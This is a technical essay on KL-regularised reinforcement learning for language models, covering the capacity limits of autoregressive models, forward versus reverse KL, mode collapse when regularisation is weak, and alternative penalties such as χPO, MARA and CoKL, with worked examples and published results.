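An autoregressive model writes one token at a time and can see what it has already written, but it has difficulty accounting for the text still to come. To match a target exactly, it must give each possible next token the right probability, which is the total target probability of all texts that continue with that token, divided by the total for all texts that begin with what the model has written so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and 100 tokens to go, the second total is a sum over 50,000¹⁰⁰ continuations.

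*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes an autoregressive model as replacing these intractable sums with learned estimates. This makes generation and supervised training straightforward. But the network can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so there are some targets that no setting of its parameters can represent.

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves this with a target that gives nonzero probability only to strings of a particular form. Each consists of a logical formula followed by true-or-false values for its variables that make the formula true. Scoring a string is quick because it only requires checking the values against the formula.

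Generating a solution is harder. The first token after the formula is the value of the first variable, and the model may give "true" a positive probability only if some solution begins with "true". Any formula can be extended with a new first variable so that the extended formula holds exactly when the new variable is false or the original formula is true. The extended formula always has a solution, but it has one beginning with "true" only if the original formula can be satisfied. A model with the correct next-token probabilities would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

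The proof assumes, as most complexity theorists believe, that no fast method exists even with stored advice whose size grows only polynomially with input length. If so, either the number of parameters or the work per token must grow faster than any polynomial in string length. More training data doesn't help, because the result concerns whether good parameters exist, not how to find them.

Lin and colleagues' construction closely resembles an alignment problem. They give a permitted string of n symbols a weight of (1/3)ⁿ⁺¹, which is its probability under a trivial reference model that writes 0, writes 1 or stops, each with probability 1/3. Their target is therefore the filtered model for that reference model and a check that runs quickly. Even if the reference model and the reward are both simple, a model with limited capacity can be unable to represent their product.

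Lin and colleagues show that for some targets, no compact autoregressive model can reliably approximate the nonzero next-token probabilities to within any constant factor, even if it uses randomness. Some of these targets, like p_β with finite rewards, give every string a positive probability.

The theorems concern what happens as strings grow longer, so they don't show whether a particular model fails on texts of a particular length. They also apply to specially built targets. Lin and colleagues leave open whether most quickly checkable sets of strings cause the same problem, and a check for politeness may be very different from a logic puzzle.

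Hidden variables can widen the set of distributions a model can represent, as the coin did in the binomial example. A model that writes a hidden string before the visible text can have a much wider range of supports over that text, including the solutions of hard puzzles. Hidden tokens that come after the visible text add nothing. Reasoning before an answer works in a similar way, and *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) notes that enough intermediate steps extend what these models can express. In alignment, however, the policy usually has to match a target over the reasoning and the answer together, whereas the wider range applies only to the marginal distribution of answers.

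Lin and colleagues also tested reweighting on ordinary text. They multiplied the probabilities of a trained autoregressive model by the exponential of a learned function, which has the same form as p_β with that function in place of r(y)/β. The reweighted model predicted text slightly but significantly better in every setting they tried, across two architectures and three datasets. This suggests that the original models had failed to capture part of the text distribution, though the learned function also added parameters, which may account for part of the gain.

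### Are large models flexible enough?

Textbooks usually illustrate the two directions by fitting a single Gaussian to a target with two peaks. Minimising forward KL produces a wide curve over both peaks and the valley between them, while minimising reverse KL produces a narrow curve on one peak. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this picture can mislead when applied to language models. When they fitted a flexible distribution instead, minimising either direction approximated both peaks well. They attribute the textbook behaviour to families of distributions that are too restricted to get the divergence near zero, and they trace lost diversity mainly to the target itself.

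A blog post, *Why does Reverse KL encourage mode collapse in RL?* (2026), goes further and asserts that language models are flexible enough for both directions to reach the same optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues' demonstration doesn't establish this, because their flexible distribution is categorical, with probabilities that can be adjusted separately, so it can represent the target by construction. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, and it has to share them among all its prompts. Still, a language model can easily give probability to two very different answers, which a single Gaussian cannot do, and to that extent the objection to the textbook picture is right.

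Lambert gives another reason for caution. His illustration starts from a policy with two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for a new task. Minimising forward KL stretches the policy over the target and draws probability away from the old peak. Minimising reverse KL moves the new peak towards the target and leaves the old one alone. Forward KL, though known for covering everything, therefore causes more forgetting in this example. Lambert uses this to explain why reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities better than supervised training does. Because the result depends on the starting policy as well as the divergence, it is hard to apply to the question of which policy is best.

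Dymetman says misspecification is typical in practice. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes reasoning models' narrow range of solutions to minimising reverse KL, and proposes approximating forward KL within each group of sampled answers. But a narrow target or a faulty optimiser can also reduce diversity, so neither the loss of diversity nor a fix for it would show whether limited capacity is the cause.

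Distillation provides more direct evidence, because the target is the distribution of a large "teacher" model that a smaller "student" learns to imitate. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained students of 546 million parameters to imitate a teacher of 1.82 billion, some with forward KL and others with reverse KL. On real text, the forward KL students had a cross-entropy of 2.42 nats and the reverse KL students had 2.70. The difference of 0.28 nats means that the reverse KL students gave the correct next token a probability about 24% lower, as a geometric average.

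So the choice of direction can matter a good deal when the student has less than a third of the teacher's parameters. But cross-entropy on data is itself a forward measure, since it averages over samples from the data and penalises omissions heavily, so a comparison based on the quality of generated text could come out differently. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that researchers distilling language models increasingly prefer reverse KL because it performs better in practice. The paper also questions a claim by Wu and colleagues that both directions reach the same optimum after enough training and so differ mainly early on, because large language models rarely have the capacity or the optimiser this would require.

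The gap may be smaller in alignment than in distillation, because the policy usually has the same architecture as the reference model and only the reward changes the target. Developers could estimate the gap with the identity from the previous section, which gives the reverse KL of any policy as log Z − J/β. With a yes-or-no reward, Z = 1 − A + A exp(1/β), where A is the reference model's pass rate, so they would need to measure only A, the policy's pass rate, and the policy's KL from the reference model.

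Suppose the reference model passes 20% of the time, β is 0.1, and a trained policy passes 90% of the time with a penalty KL(π‖π_ref) of 3 nats. Then log Z ≈ 8.39 and J/β = 9 − 3 = 6, so the policy's reverse KL to the target is about 2.39 nats. About 0.54 of this is leakage and 1.85 is shape, so most of the error comes from how the policy divides probability among outputs with the same reward. Limited capacity accounts for at most the full 2.39 nats, and possibly less, because better training might bring the same network closer to the target.

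## Why does weak regularisation concentrate a limited model on a few outputs?

A yes-or-no reward gives all passing outputs the same score, so only the penalty for diverging from the reference model favours a policy that keeps several of them. When the penalty weight β is small, a limited model can often raise the objective J more by failing less often than by keeping its outputs varied. Dymetman argues that this pushes training towards a few memorised outputs, and tests this on a model small enough to calculate exactly.

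### The target as β falls

With β = 0, J is just the pass rate. Every policy that never fails then has J = 1, whether it always writes the same passing output or uses all of them. Any positive β breaks the tie in favour of the filtered model:

p\*(y) = π_ref(y)/A if y passes, and 0 if it fails

As before, A is the reference model's pass rate. Substituting this into the penalty gives, for any policy q that never fails,

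KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖p\*) + log(1/A)

The last term is the same for all such policies, so the filtered model p\* is the one closest to the reference model. It keeps the reference model's proportions among passing outputs, so if the reference model nearly always gives the same correct answer, p\* does too.

The target p_β keeps those proportions too, at every β. It differs from p\* only because it leaves some probability on failing outputs, namely

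(1 − A) / (1 − A + A exp(1/β))

This is also the total variation between the two distributions. With A = 10%, it is 55% at β = 0.5, 10% at β ≈ 0.23 and 0.04% at β = 0.1. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) proves that the total variation tends to zero as β falls. KL(p\*‖p_β) also tends to zero, by the formula given earlier.

KL(π‖p\*) is infinite for any policy with a nonzero probability of failure, so reinforcement learning can target p\* only indirectly, by making β small.

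### Choosing β by its pass rate

If μ is the pass rate of the target p_β, then

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A)

A target that passes 90% of the time needs β ≈ 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, and β ≈ 0.45 if it passes 50%. If the reference model already passes 90% of the time, it is the target and β is infinite. Dymetman therefore finds the target's pass rate, μ, easier to interpret than β, and suggests estimating the reference model's pass rate, A, from a batch of its outputs, then calculating β from A and the desired μ.

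The same β also produces different target pass rates on different prompts. At β ≈ 0.455, the target pass rate is 90% on a prompt with A = 50%, 50% on one with A = 10%, and 8% on one with A = 1%.

The formula needs adjusting for GRPO, which divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that this multiplies β by √(p(1 − p)), apart from a small stabilising constant, where p is the policy's current pass rate. As the pass rate rises from 50% to 99%, the effective β falls from half its nominal value to about a tenth, so regularisation weakens as the policy approaches a perfect score. Mroueh's analysis assumes a policy of unlimited capacity, so weaker regularisation alone doesn't imply that the policy loses variety.

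### Why the pass rate comes to dominate

For a yes-or-no reward, the reverse KL from a policy with pass rate μ_π to the target is

KL(π‖p_β) = (1 − μ_π)/β + KL(π‖π_ref) + C

where C is the same for every policy. A policy's failures cost 1/β nats per unit of probability, while the cost of straying from the reference model doesn't depend on β.

If a policy that rarely fails drops half of its passing outputs, measured by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion, its divergence from the reference model rises by about log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The change still lowers the total loss if it raises the pass rate by more than 0.69β, which is 6.9 percentage points at β = 0.1 and 0.07 points at β = 0.001. Kruszewski and colleagues used β = 0.001 for two of the methods they compared. At that value, going from a thousand equally likely solutions to one would lower the loss if it raised the pass rate by more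 than about 0.7 points.

A policy that can represent p\* can't raise its pass rate by concentrating on a few outputs, because p\* already passes every time. The trade-off arises only when the model can't reduce its failures without giving up some of its good outputs. Dymetman gives an example with five outputs, three of which pass, and a reference model that passes half the time. One candidate policy nearly reproduces p\* but fails 7% of the time. A second fails only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one output. The second is much further from p\* in total variation (0.54, against 0.07 for the first), yet it has the lower reverse KL to the target once β is below about 0.064.

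A limited model's most reliable policies tend to be narrow because an autoregressive model can write one memorised output just by giving high probability to a single next token at each step, while matching p\* may require the intractable sums described earlier. Dymetman concludes that lowering β tends to drive a misspecified model towards fewer and fewer passing outputs.

Dymetman calls this a qualitative prediction because it combines an exact identity with general observations about what is easy for autoregressive models. The argument also covers only one prompt. A real model would have to memorise answers to thousands of prompts, and it can't memorise answers to prompts absent from training. He leaves the extension to many prompts open.

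### The bigram experiment

Dymetman's main test uses the three-token sequences described earlier. Each token is 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 sequences. The reference model conditions each token on all the earlier ones. Its probabilities are random but fairly even, and about 35% of its samples pass.

The policy is a bigram model with 21 parameters. It chooses the third token based only on the second, so it cannot use the first token, which the third is supposed to match. Dymetman trained it by gradient ascent on J for 8,000 steps at each β, using exact gradients.

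| β | Entropy (nats) | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest widely spread |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

For comparison, the filtered model's entropy is about 2.0 and the reference model's is about 3.1. As β fell, the policy's pass rate approached 100%. Its total variation from p\* fell at first, because the policy moved probability away from failing sequences, and then rose as the policy concentrated on fewer sequences. Calculated from the probabilities in the table, the total variation was about 0.5 at β = 0.2 and 0.64 at β = 0.1, and it levelled off near 0.67. A direct search among bigram policies found one with a total variation of 0.37.

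The best bigram policy under forward KL, KL(p\*‖π), keeps far more variety than the policy trained on J with the smallest β. Its forward KL is about 1.02, compared with 6.3. But minimising forward KL achieves almost nothing here over the reference model. It raises the pass rate only from 35% to about 39%, and the reference model's forward KL is already log(1/0.35) ≈ 1.05. If each output can be checked, sampling from the reference model and discarding the failures gives p\* exactly and takes about 2.9 attempts per passing output. The forward KL policy would need about 2.6 attempts, but its passing outputs would not follow p\* exactly.

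The policy trained on J is further from p\* than either alternative in forward KL and total variation. Dymetman describes it as further in every metric, but it scores higher than both alternatives on J itself. At β = 0.1, a policy that always writes 000 has J ≈ 0.78, while the forward KL policy's J can't exceed its pass rate of 0.39.

The pattern also holds on average across eight random reference models. At β = 0.02, the trained policies had a mean pass rate of 99.6% and a mean entropy of 0.23. Their mean total variation from p\* was 0.70, compared with 0.36 for the best policies found by direct search.

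### How much of the collapse comes from limited capacity?

Limited capacity explains why the bigram policy drops most of the nine passing sequences. Once the middle token is fixed, the policy's first and third tokens are independent. To pass every time, it must therefore use the same outer token whenever it writes a given middle token. With three middle tokens, it can keep at most three passing sequences. At β = 0.2 it settled on 000, 111 and 222, which together have about 51% of the probability under p\*.

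It does not explain the further collapse from three sequences to one. For any policy that never fails,

J(q) = 1 − β log(1/A) − β KL(q‖p\*)

The last divergence is log(1/0.51) ≈ 0.67 for a policy that keeps those three sequences in their original proportions, and log(1/0.33) ≈ 1.11 for one that writes only 000, which has about 33% of the probability under p\*. The three-sequence policy has the higher J at every β, by about 0.44β, and the bigram model can get as close to it as we like. So the best bigram policy never writes only 000, and training failed to find a better one.

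Training may miss the mixture because, at β = 0.01, the mixture's advantage in J is only about 0.004, while eliminating the reference model's failures is worth up to 0.65. Early steps therefore improve the pass rate almost exclusively, and the policy may have lost the other sequences by the time failures are rare. Dymetman calls the shortfall due to training the optimisation gap, as distinct from the misspecification gap. The test described earlier isolates the optimisation gap because the policy could represent the target. In that test, he started the policy from the solution for a moderate β. He doesn't report doing the same with the bigram policy, which would directly test how much of its collapse training could avoid.

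Gradient ascent can narrow a policy even when the policy has a separate adjustable score for every output. Suppose its starting probabilities are (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), the first two outputs pass, the third fails, and β = 0. The gradient for each score is the output's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which gives (0.16, 0.08, −0.24). The score of the more likely passing output therefore rises twice as much as the other's, although both outputs have the same reward. If training continues in very small steps until failures fall to 1%, the probabilities are about (0.88, 0.11, 0.01). The ratio between the two passing outputs rises from 2:1 to 8:1, whereas the filtered model would have kept it at 2:1.

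Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, describe the same feedback in GRPO and also consider the effect of sampling. In their small test, with three correct outputs, no penalty and no limit on capacity, the policy collapsed onto whichever correct output was most likely at the start. When all outputs started equally likely, chance differences in the samples determined which one it collapsed onto.

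These results seem to conflict with *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which finds that reinforcement learning tends towards the solutions closest to the original model and forgets less than supervised training. Both can hold if "closest" is relative to the alternatives being compared. In the example above, a policy that always writes the first output is 0.92 nats from the starting policy. That is closer than always writing the second output, at 1.61 nats, but further than the filtered model, at 0.51. Reinforcement learning may therefore stay nearer to its starting point than supervised training and still lose many good outputs.

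### The same trade in a theorem prover

Kruszewski and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to write proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks each proof automatically. They tested it on 200 problems held out from training, measuring how often a single attempt passed and the share of problems for which at least one of 256 attempts passed.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of 256 |
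|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |

Without a penalty, the model became much more reliable on a single attempt, but within 256 attempts it solved 11 fewer problems than the original model, which solved 173. On one problem, it produced 16 identical proofs in 16 attempts. With a penalty of β = 0.1, single-attempt reliability improved less, but there was no net loss in problems solved within 256 attempts.

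The theory predicts this trade-off, but this result doesn't show that limited capacity is the cause. At β = 0.1, the formula above gives a target pass rate of over 95% for any problem that the original model solves even once in a thousand attempts. The trained model's 60.7% is far below that target, at least on unseen problems. With β = 0, J is the same for all policies that never fail, so the 16 identical proofs may come from the training path alone.

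Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the lost diversity to using reverse KL with a restricted family of policies. Several models they trained with α-DPG, a method that matches the filtered model directly under other divergences, kept more coverage. But they acknowledge that a divergence can affect both which policy in the family is best and the path that training takes, and they leave separating the two effects to future work. They suggest starting with a divergence that favours coverage and moving gradually towards reverse KL. If the final model kept more diversity than one trained near reverse KL from the start, the training path would be at least partly responsible.

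Dymetman also cites *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), which reports that success over many attempts fell both without a penalty and with a reverse KL penalty. This evidence is less direct because the comparison appears to change the penalty, which also changes the target.

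## Does changing the regulariser do the same as changing the matching divergence?

Changing the regularising divergence changes the target, but changing the matching divergence does not. Despite this difference, researchers have sometimes used the known properties of matching divergences to explain the effects of changing the regulariser.

### The optimum under a forward KL penalty

Suppose we replace the usual penalty with KL(π_ref‖π), so that the objective becomes

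J_fwd(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − β KL(π_ref‖π)

The part that depends on the policy is Σ_y [π(y) r(y) + β π_ref(y) log π(y)]. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot help, so the derivative with respect to π(y) has the same value, Λ, for every output:

r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = Λ, and therefore π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Probabilities are positive, so Λ must exceed the highest reward. As Λ rises from there, the total probability falls from infinity towards zero, so exactly one value of Λ makes it equal one. In the three-output example, that value is about 1.228, which gives the optimum mentioned earlier, about (0.458, 0.085, 0.458).

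GX-Chen and colleagues, who derive this formula, assume that the reference model can produce at least one output with the highest reward. Otherwise the optimum can give probability to outputs that π_ref never produces, because KL(π_ref‖π) adds no penalty for them. If we add a fourth output to the example, with reward 2 and a reference probability of zero, the optimum gives it about 74%, whereas the usual penalty would rule it out.

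They also prove that, unless the reward is constant, the gradient of J_fwd is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. We can still work out what a limited policy minimises. If G is the optimum and the policy stays within the reference model's support, substituting the formula for G gives

J_fwd(G) − J_fwd(π) = β E_{y∼π_ref}[π(y)/G(y) − 1 − log(π(y)/G(y))]

The bracket is zero where the two probabilities agree and positive elsewhere. Like forward KL, it grows without limit as the policy's probability of an output approaches zero. But the weights come from the reference model rather than the target, and putting too much probability on an output also adds to the penalty.

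The two-token policy from earlier, which writes b with probability θ at each position, is an example of this under limited capacity. Its failure rate is 2θ(1 − θ), and J_fwd is largest when that rate equals β.

| Objective, with β ≈ 0.313 | Best unrestricted policy | Best two-token policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with the usual penalty | (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) | (0.953, 0.047, 0.001) |
| Forward KL to p_β | (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) | (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) |
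| Reward with a forward KL penalty | (0.458, 0.085, 0.458) | (0.650, 0.313, 0.038) |

With a forward KL penalty, the limited-capacity policy is still about 17 times as likely to produce one good output as the other, whereas with forward KL matching it is equally likely to produce either.

### One formula for many penalties

The same argument works for the whole f-divergence family. With a penalty β D_f(π, π_ref), the optimum satisfies

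r(y) = β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant

Wang and colleagues used this formula in 2023 to extend direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. DPO writes the reward in terms of the policy and fits the policy to annotators' choices directly. In the extended method, f-DPO, the loss for a preferred output y_w and a rejected output y_l is

−log σ(β f′(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β f′(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))

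The constant cancels, so nobody has to estimate it. The formula requires that the reference model give every output nonzero probability, that f′ be invertible, and that zero lie outside the domain of f′. For the usual divergences, the last condition means that f′ falls to minus infinity as the ratio approaches zero, so the optimum also gives every output nonzero probability.

Reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon all qualify. Total variation does not, because its f′ takes only two values. The chi-squared divergence, with f(t) = (t − 1)², does not qualify either. In the three-output example, a chi-squared penalty makes (0.5, 0, 0.5) optimal, and the formula then gives a reward gap of 0.94 instead of the true 1.

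The experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on a public dataset of preferences between chat responses. They measured how accurately the model distinguished preferred responses from rejected ones, and what share of the two-word sequences in its outputs were distinct.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
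| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 0.159 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 0.210 |

Wang and colleagues read this as a trade-off between alignment and diversity, and attributed the low diversity under reverse KL to mode-seeking. But guessing would score 50%, so the forward KL model had learned little about the preferences, and a model that has barely changed keeps most of its original diversity. The same β also restrains the model by different amounts under different penalties. The results therefore don't show that the forward KL penalty has a more diverse optimum at the same level of alignment.

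### What a penalty guards against

A learned reward can be badly wrong about outputs that annotators never saw. Suppose it overrates one output that the reference model produces once in a million samples and gives every other output the same score. We can use the formula above to calculate how large the error must be before that output takes half of the target's probability.

| Penalty | Error needed |
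|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 1.1β |
| Forward KL | 2β |
| Reverse KL | 13.8β |
| Chi-squared plus reverse KL | about 500,000β |

A forward KL penalty offers little protection here. If the model gives half of its probability to a new output, the probability of everything else halves, and the penalty is only about log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats however rare the new output was. A reverse KL penalty increases with the rarity of the new output, but only logarithmically.

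The last row is the penalty used in χPO, which Huang and colleagues proposed in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024). The penalty is half the chi-squared divergence plus reverse KL, so f′(t) = t + log t, and χPO replaces DPO's logarithm with this function. The linear term heavily penalises multiplying a rare output's probability by a large factor, which guards against overoptimisation, the exploitation of reward errors where data are scarce. The logarithm keeps every probability above zero, so the reward formula still holds. In the three-output example, the optimum is about (0.468, 0.064, 0.468).

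Xiao and colleagues had a different worry in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). They wanted to prevent "preference collapse", in which the policy nearly stops giving answers that a minority prefers. Their preference-matching regulariser rewards entropy. GX-Chen and colleagues give the optimum for a KL penalty of weight β combined with an entropy bonus of weight η:

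π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) exp(r(y)/(β + η))

Preference matching corresponds to β = 0 and η = 1, so π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)). The policy's odds between any two answers then equal the Bradley–Terry odds that annotators prefer one to the other. If 10% of annotators prefer A to B, the policy gives A 10% of the pair's combined probability, whereas the usual target at β = 0.1 gave it about three in ten billion.

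χPO ties the policy more tightly to the reference model, whereas preference matching removes the reference model and leaves only the reward to keep the policy from producing gibberish. Xiao and colleagues also propose a conditional version of preference matching for natural language.

### When the target itself is concentrated

For the usual penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues look at the odds between two outputs under the target:

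p_β(y₁)/p_β(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

If the reference model gives both outputs the same probability, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 produces odds of e¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10⁴³. A perfectly optimised model with unlimited capacity would then, in practice, produce only the better output. If two outputs have equal rewards, the target keeps the reference model's odds between them, so weakening the penalty doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to an equally rewarded common one.

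If the less likely of two outputs under the reference policy has the higher reward, one value of β makes them equally probable under the optimised policy. In one simulation, the outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. Dividing the difference in reward by the difference in log-probability gives β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13, and the more probable output under the optimised policy changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

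*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same optimum. Since p_β gives every output some probability if the reference model does, the paper infers that the policy cannot collapse. But an output with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice, so a target can have full support but no useful diversity.

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, and less on the type of KL penalty. When two outputs have equal rewards, the type doesn't affect their odds, because either penalty leaves those odds as they were in the reference model. The type can matter a lot when the rewards differ. If the reference model makes two outputs equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, a forward KL penalty with β = 0.001 gives odds of only about 200 to 1. That target is still concentrated,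 but the lower-reward output would turn up in a large sample.

### Rescaling the reward

If the objective asks for the wrong distribution, we can change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which works on each batch of samples:

1. Choose a threshold τ above which an output counts as good.
2. Among the good outputs, take the one that the reference model finds most likely as the anchor z.
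3. Replace the reward of every good output y with r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)), and leave the other rewards alone.

The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference, so under the usual penalty the new target gives all good outputs the same probability. The bonus is small when β is small. A good output 40 times less likely than the anchor gets a bonus of 0.37 at β = 0.1 and 0.0037 at β = 0.001.

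In the simplest test, a language model with 3 billion parameters had to pick 1 or 2 at random and received the same reward for either answer. With the ordinary reward, all but one of the runs collapsed onto a single answer, while many runs with MARA produced both answers about equally often.

They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on open-ended requests, scored its answers with a reward model not used in training, and counted how many were functionally distinct.

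| Training | Held-out reward | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO, a similar algorithm | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers, so only the forward KL version is clearly more varied than the baselines. A measure based on differences in meaning showed no improvement over the baselines. In drug design, MARA raised the average number of unique high-scoring molecules by about 4% on each of two tasks at the lower of two score thresholds, but did not clearly increase the number of structurally distinct groups.

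Equal probability for every good output is also a questionable goal for text. Most ways of writing a correct answer, such as padding a correct proof with irrelevant sentences, are unlikely under the reference model. A policy that matched the MARA target would often produce such answers. Training may never reach that target, because MARA can only adjust outputs that the policy samples.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also changes the reward term. It argues that maximising average reward drives the policy towards collapse and that a KL penalty only counteracts this, so it divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability. This is meant to make outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. The KL penalty is then needed only to control how closely the policy follows the reference model.

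### Yes-or-no rewards

A theorem in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with a yes-or-no reward, the optimum under a forward KL penalty keeps the reference model's proportions among correct outputs and among incorrect ones, just as the usual target does. Only the pass rate changes, from the reference model's rate A to

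½[1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βA)]

If A is strictly between zero and one, the success rate under the forward penalty lies above A and below one for every positive β, as it does under the usual penalty. In the three-output example, it is 91.5%, compared with 98% under the usual penalty. With A = 10%, the forward penalty gives 59% at β = 0.5, compared with 45% under the usual one, and 91% at β = 0.1, compared with 99.96%. As β approaches zero, the failure rate shrinks exponentially in 1/β under the usual penalty, but only in proportion to β under the forward one.

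On a single prompt with a yes-or-no reward, switching to a forward KL penalty therefore has the same effect on the target as changing β. The forward KL optimum (0.458, 0.085, 0.458) is also the usual target at β ≈ 0.594. With that larger β and the usual penalty, the best two-token policy is about (0.676, 0.292, 0.032), close to the (0.650, 0.313, 0.038) found under the forward KL penalty. In this example, most of the apparent effect of the penalty's direction comes from the change in target. Across many prompts the match is only approximate, because the equivalent β depends on A.

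The same paper proposes Correctness-Conditioned KL (CoKL), a penalty that doesn't depend on the pass rate because it compares the two models only after discarding their incorrect outputs. A policy can then raise its pass rate to 100% without incurring any penalty, as long as it keeps the proportions among correct outputs, so the exact optimum is the filtered model p\*. Under the usual penalty, the optimum only approaches p\* as β falls.

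The paper tested several penalties on a small neural network with a finite set of actions, using exact gradients. At a pass rate of about 96%, CoKL kept more of the correct actions than reverse KL, forward KL or Jensen–Shannon. The optimum under each of these four penalties preserves the reference model's proportions among correct actions, and exact gradients have no sampling noise, so the loss of correct actions must come from limited capacity or incomplete optimisation.

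### Why experiments can still favour forward KL

*The Choice of Divergence* reports large benefits from forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries for the BIRD benchmark, then tested it on both BIRD and Spider, a similar benchmark it wasn't trained on. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly in its single most likely attempt and in at least one of 16 sampled attempts.

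| Training | BIRD, one | BIRD, 16 | Spider, one | Spider, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

Both alternatives beat GRPO in every column, although over 16 attempts they remain below the untrained model. Forward and reverse KL are nearly tied on BIRD. They differ more on Spider and most on mathematics, where the models trained on queries averaged 61.0% with forward KL and 48.5% with reverse KL over several attempts. When the models were trained on mathematics, the two alternatives again had higher multi-attempt averages than GRPO for both models tested, but the Llama model still got worse with training, though by less than with GRPO.

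Li and colleagues did not optimise J_fwd, so their results do not necessarily contradict those of GX-Chen and colleagues. Before training, they sampled the original model eight times on each prompt. For the Llama model, they put prompts that it solved at least six times into an easier set and the rest into a harder set. On the harder set, the policy trained on reward with no penalty. On the easier set, it trained on the divergence with no reward, using the original model's correct answers.

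With forward KL, the second part is supervised training on the model's own correct answers, which Li and colleagues compare to rehearsal. This amounts to forward KL matching on the easier prompts, where the target is approximately the filtered model. The policy does not trade reward against KL(π_ref‖π) on either set of prompts, so the experiment does not test the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues analyse.

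One variant, which applied both the reward and a Jensen–Shannon term to every prompt, comes closer to doing so. It raised the BIRD score over 16 attempts to 76.6%, above the untrained model's, but its single-attempt score fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's. With the penalty applied to every prompt, the trade-off between coverage and reliability returned. Li and colleagues also blame the fact that, for prompts the original model rarely solved, this variant used a single correct answer, which the policy could copy.

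The main comparison changes both the direction of KL and the use of rehearsal, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. Rehearsing the same prompts under reverse KL would separate the two effects. The closest evidence comes from runs with intermediate divergences, apparently on the same split of prompts. As the divergence moved towards forward KL, the Spider score over 16 attempts rose from 80.1% to 82.5%, 83.6% and 85.7%. Direction therefore probably matters as well, at least for what the model retains outside its training task.

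The CoKL paper reports a similar pattern in models trained on mathematics and then on chat. On a scale where 100 means that all the mathematical gains survived and 0 is the result without a penalty, an ordinary reverse KL penalty scored 68, 26 and −340 for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A forward KL penalty scored 71, 73 and 45, and CoKL scored 72, 75 and 46. The −340 may exaggerate the damage, because the scale divides by how much the model forgot without a penalty, which can be small. Even so, the theorem about optima predicts no such gap between the penalties, so the gap probably comes from how real models approach their targets.

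### Telling a concentrated target from a poor approximation

Developers can check which problem they have by comparing odds. For two outputs, calculate

e = log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) − (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

The last two terms subtract the log-odds under the target. If the policy matches p_β, e is zero for every pair. Computing e does not require the constant Z. For another penalty with an invertible f′, the equivalent check is whether r(y) − β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for all outputs.

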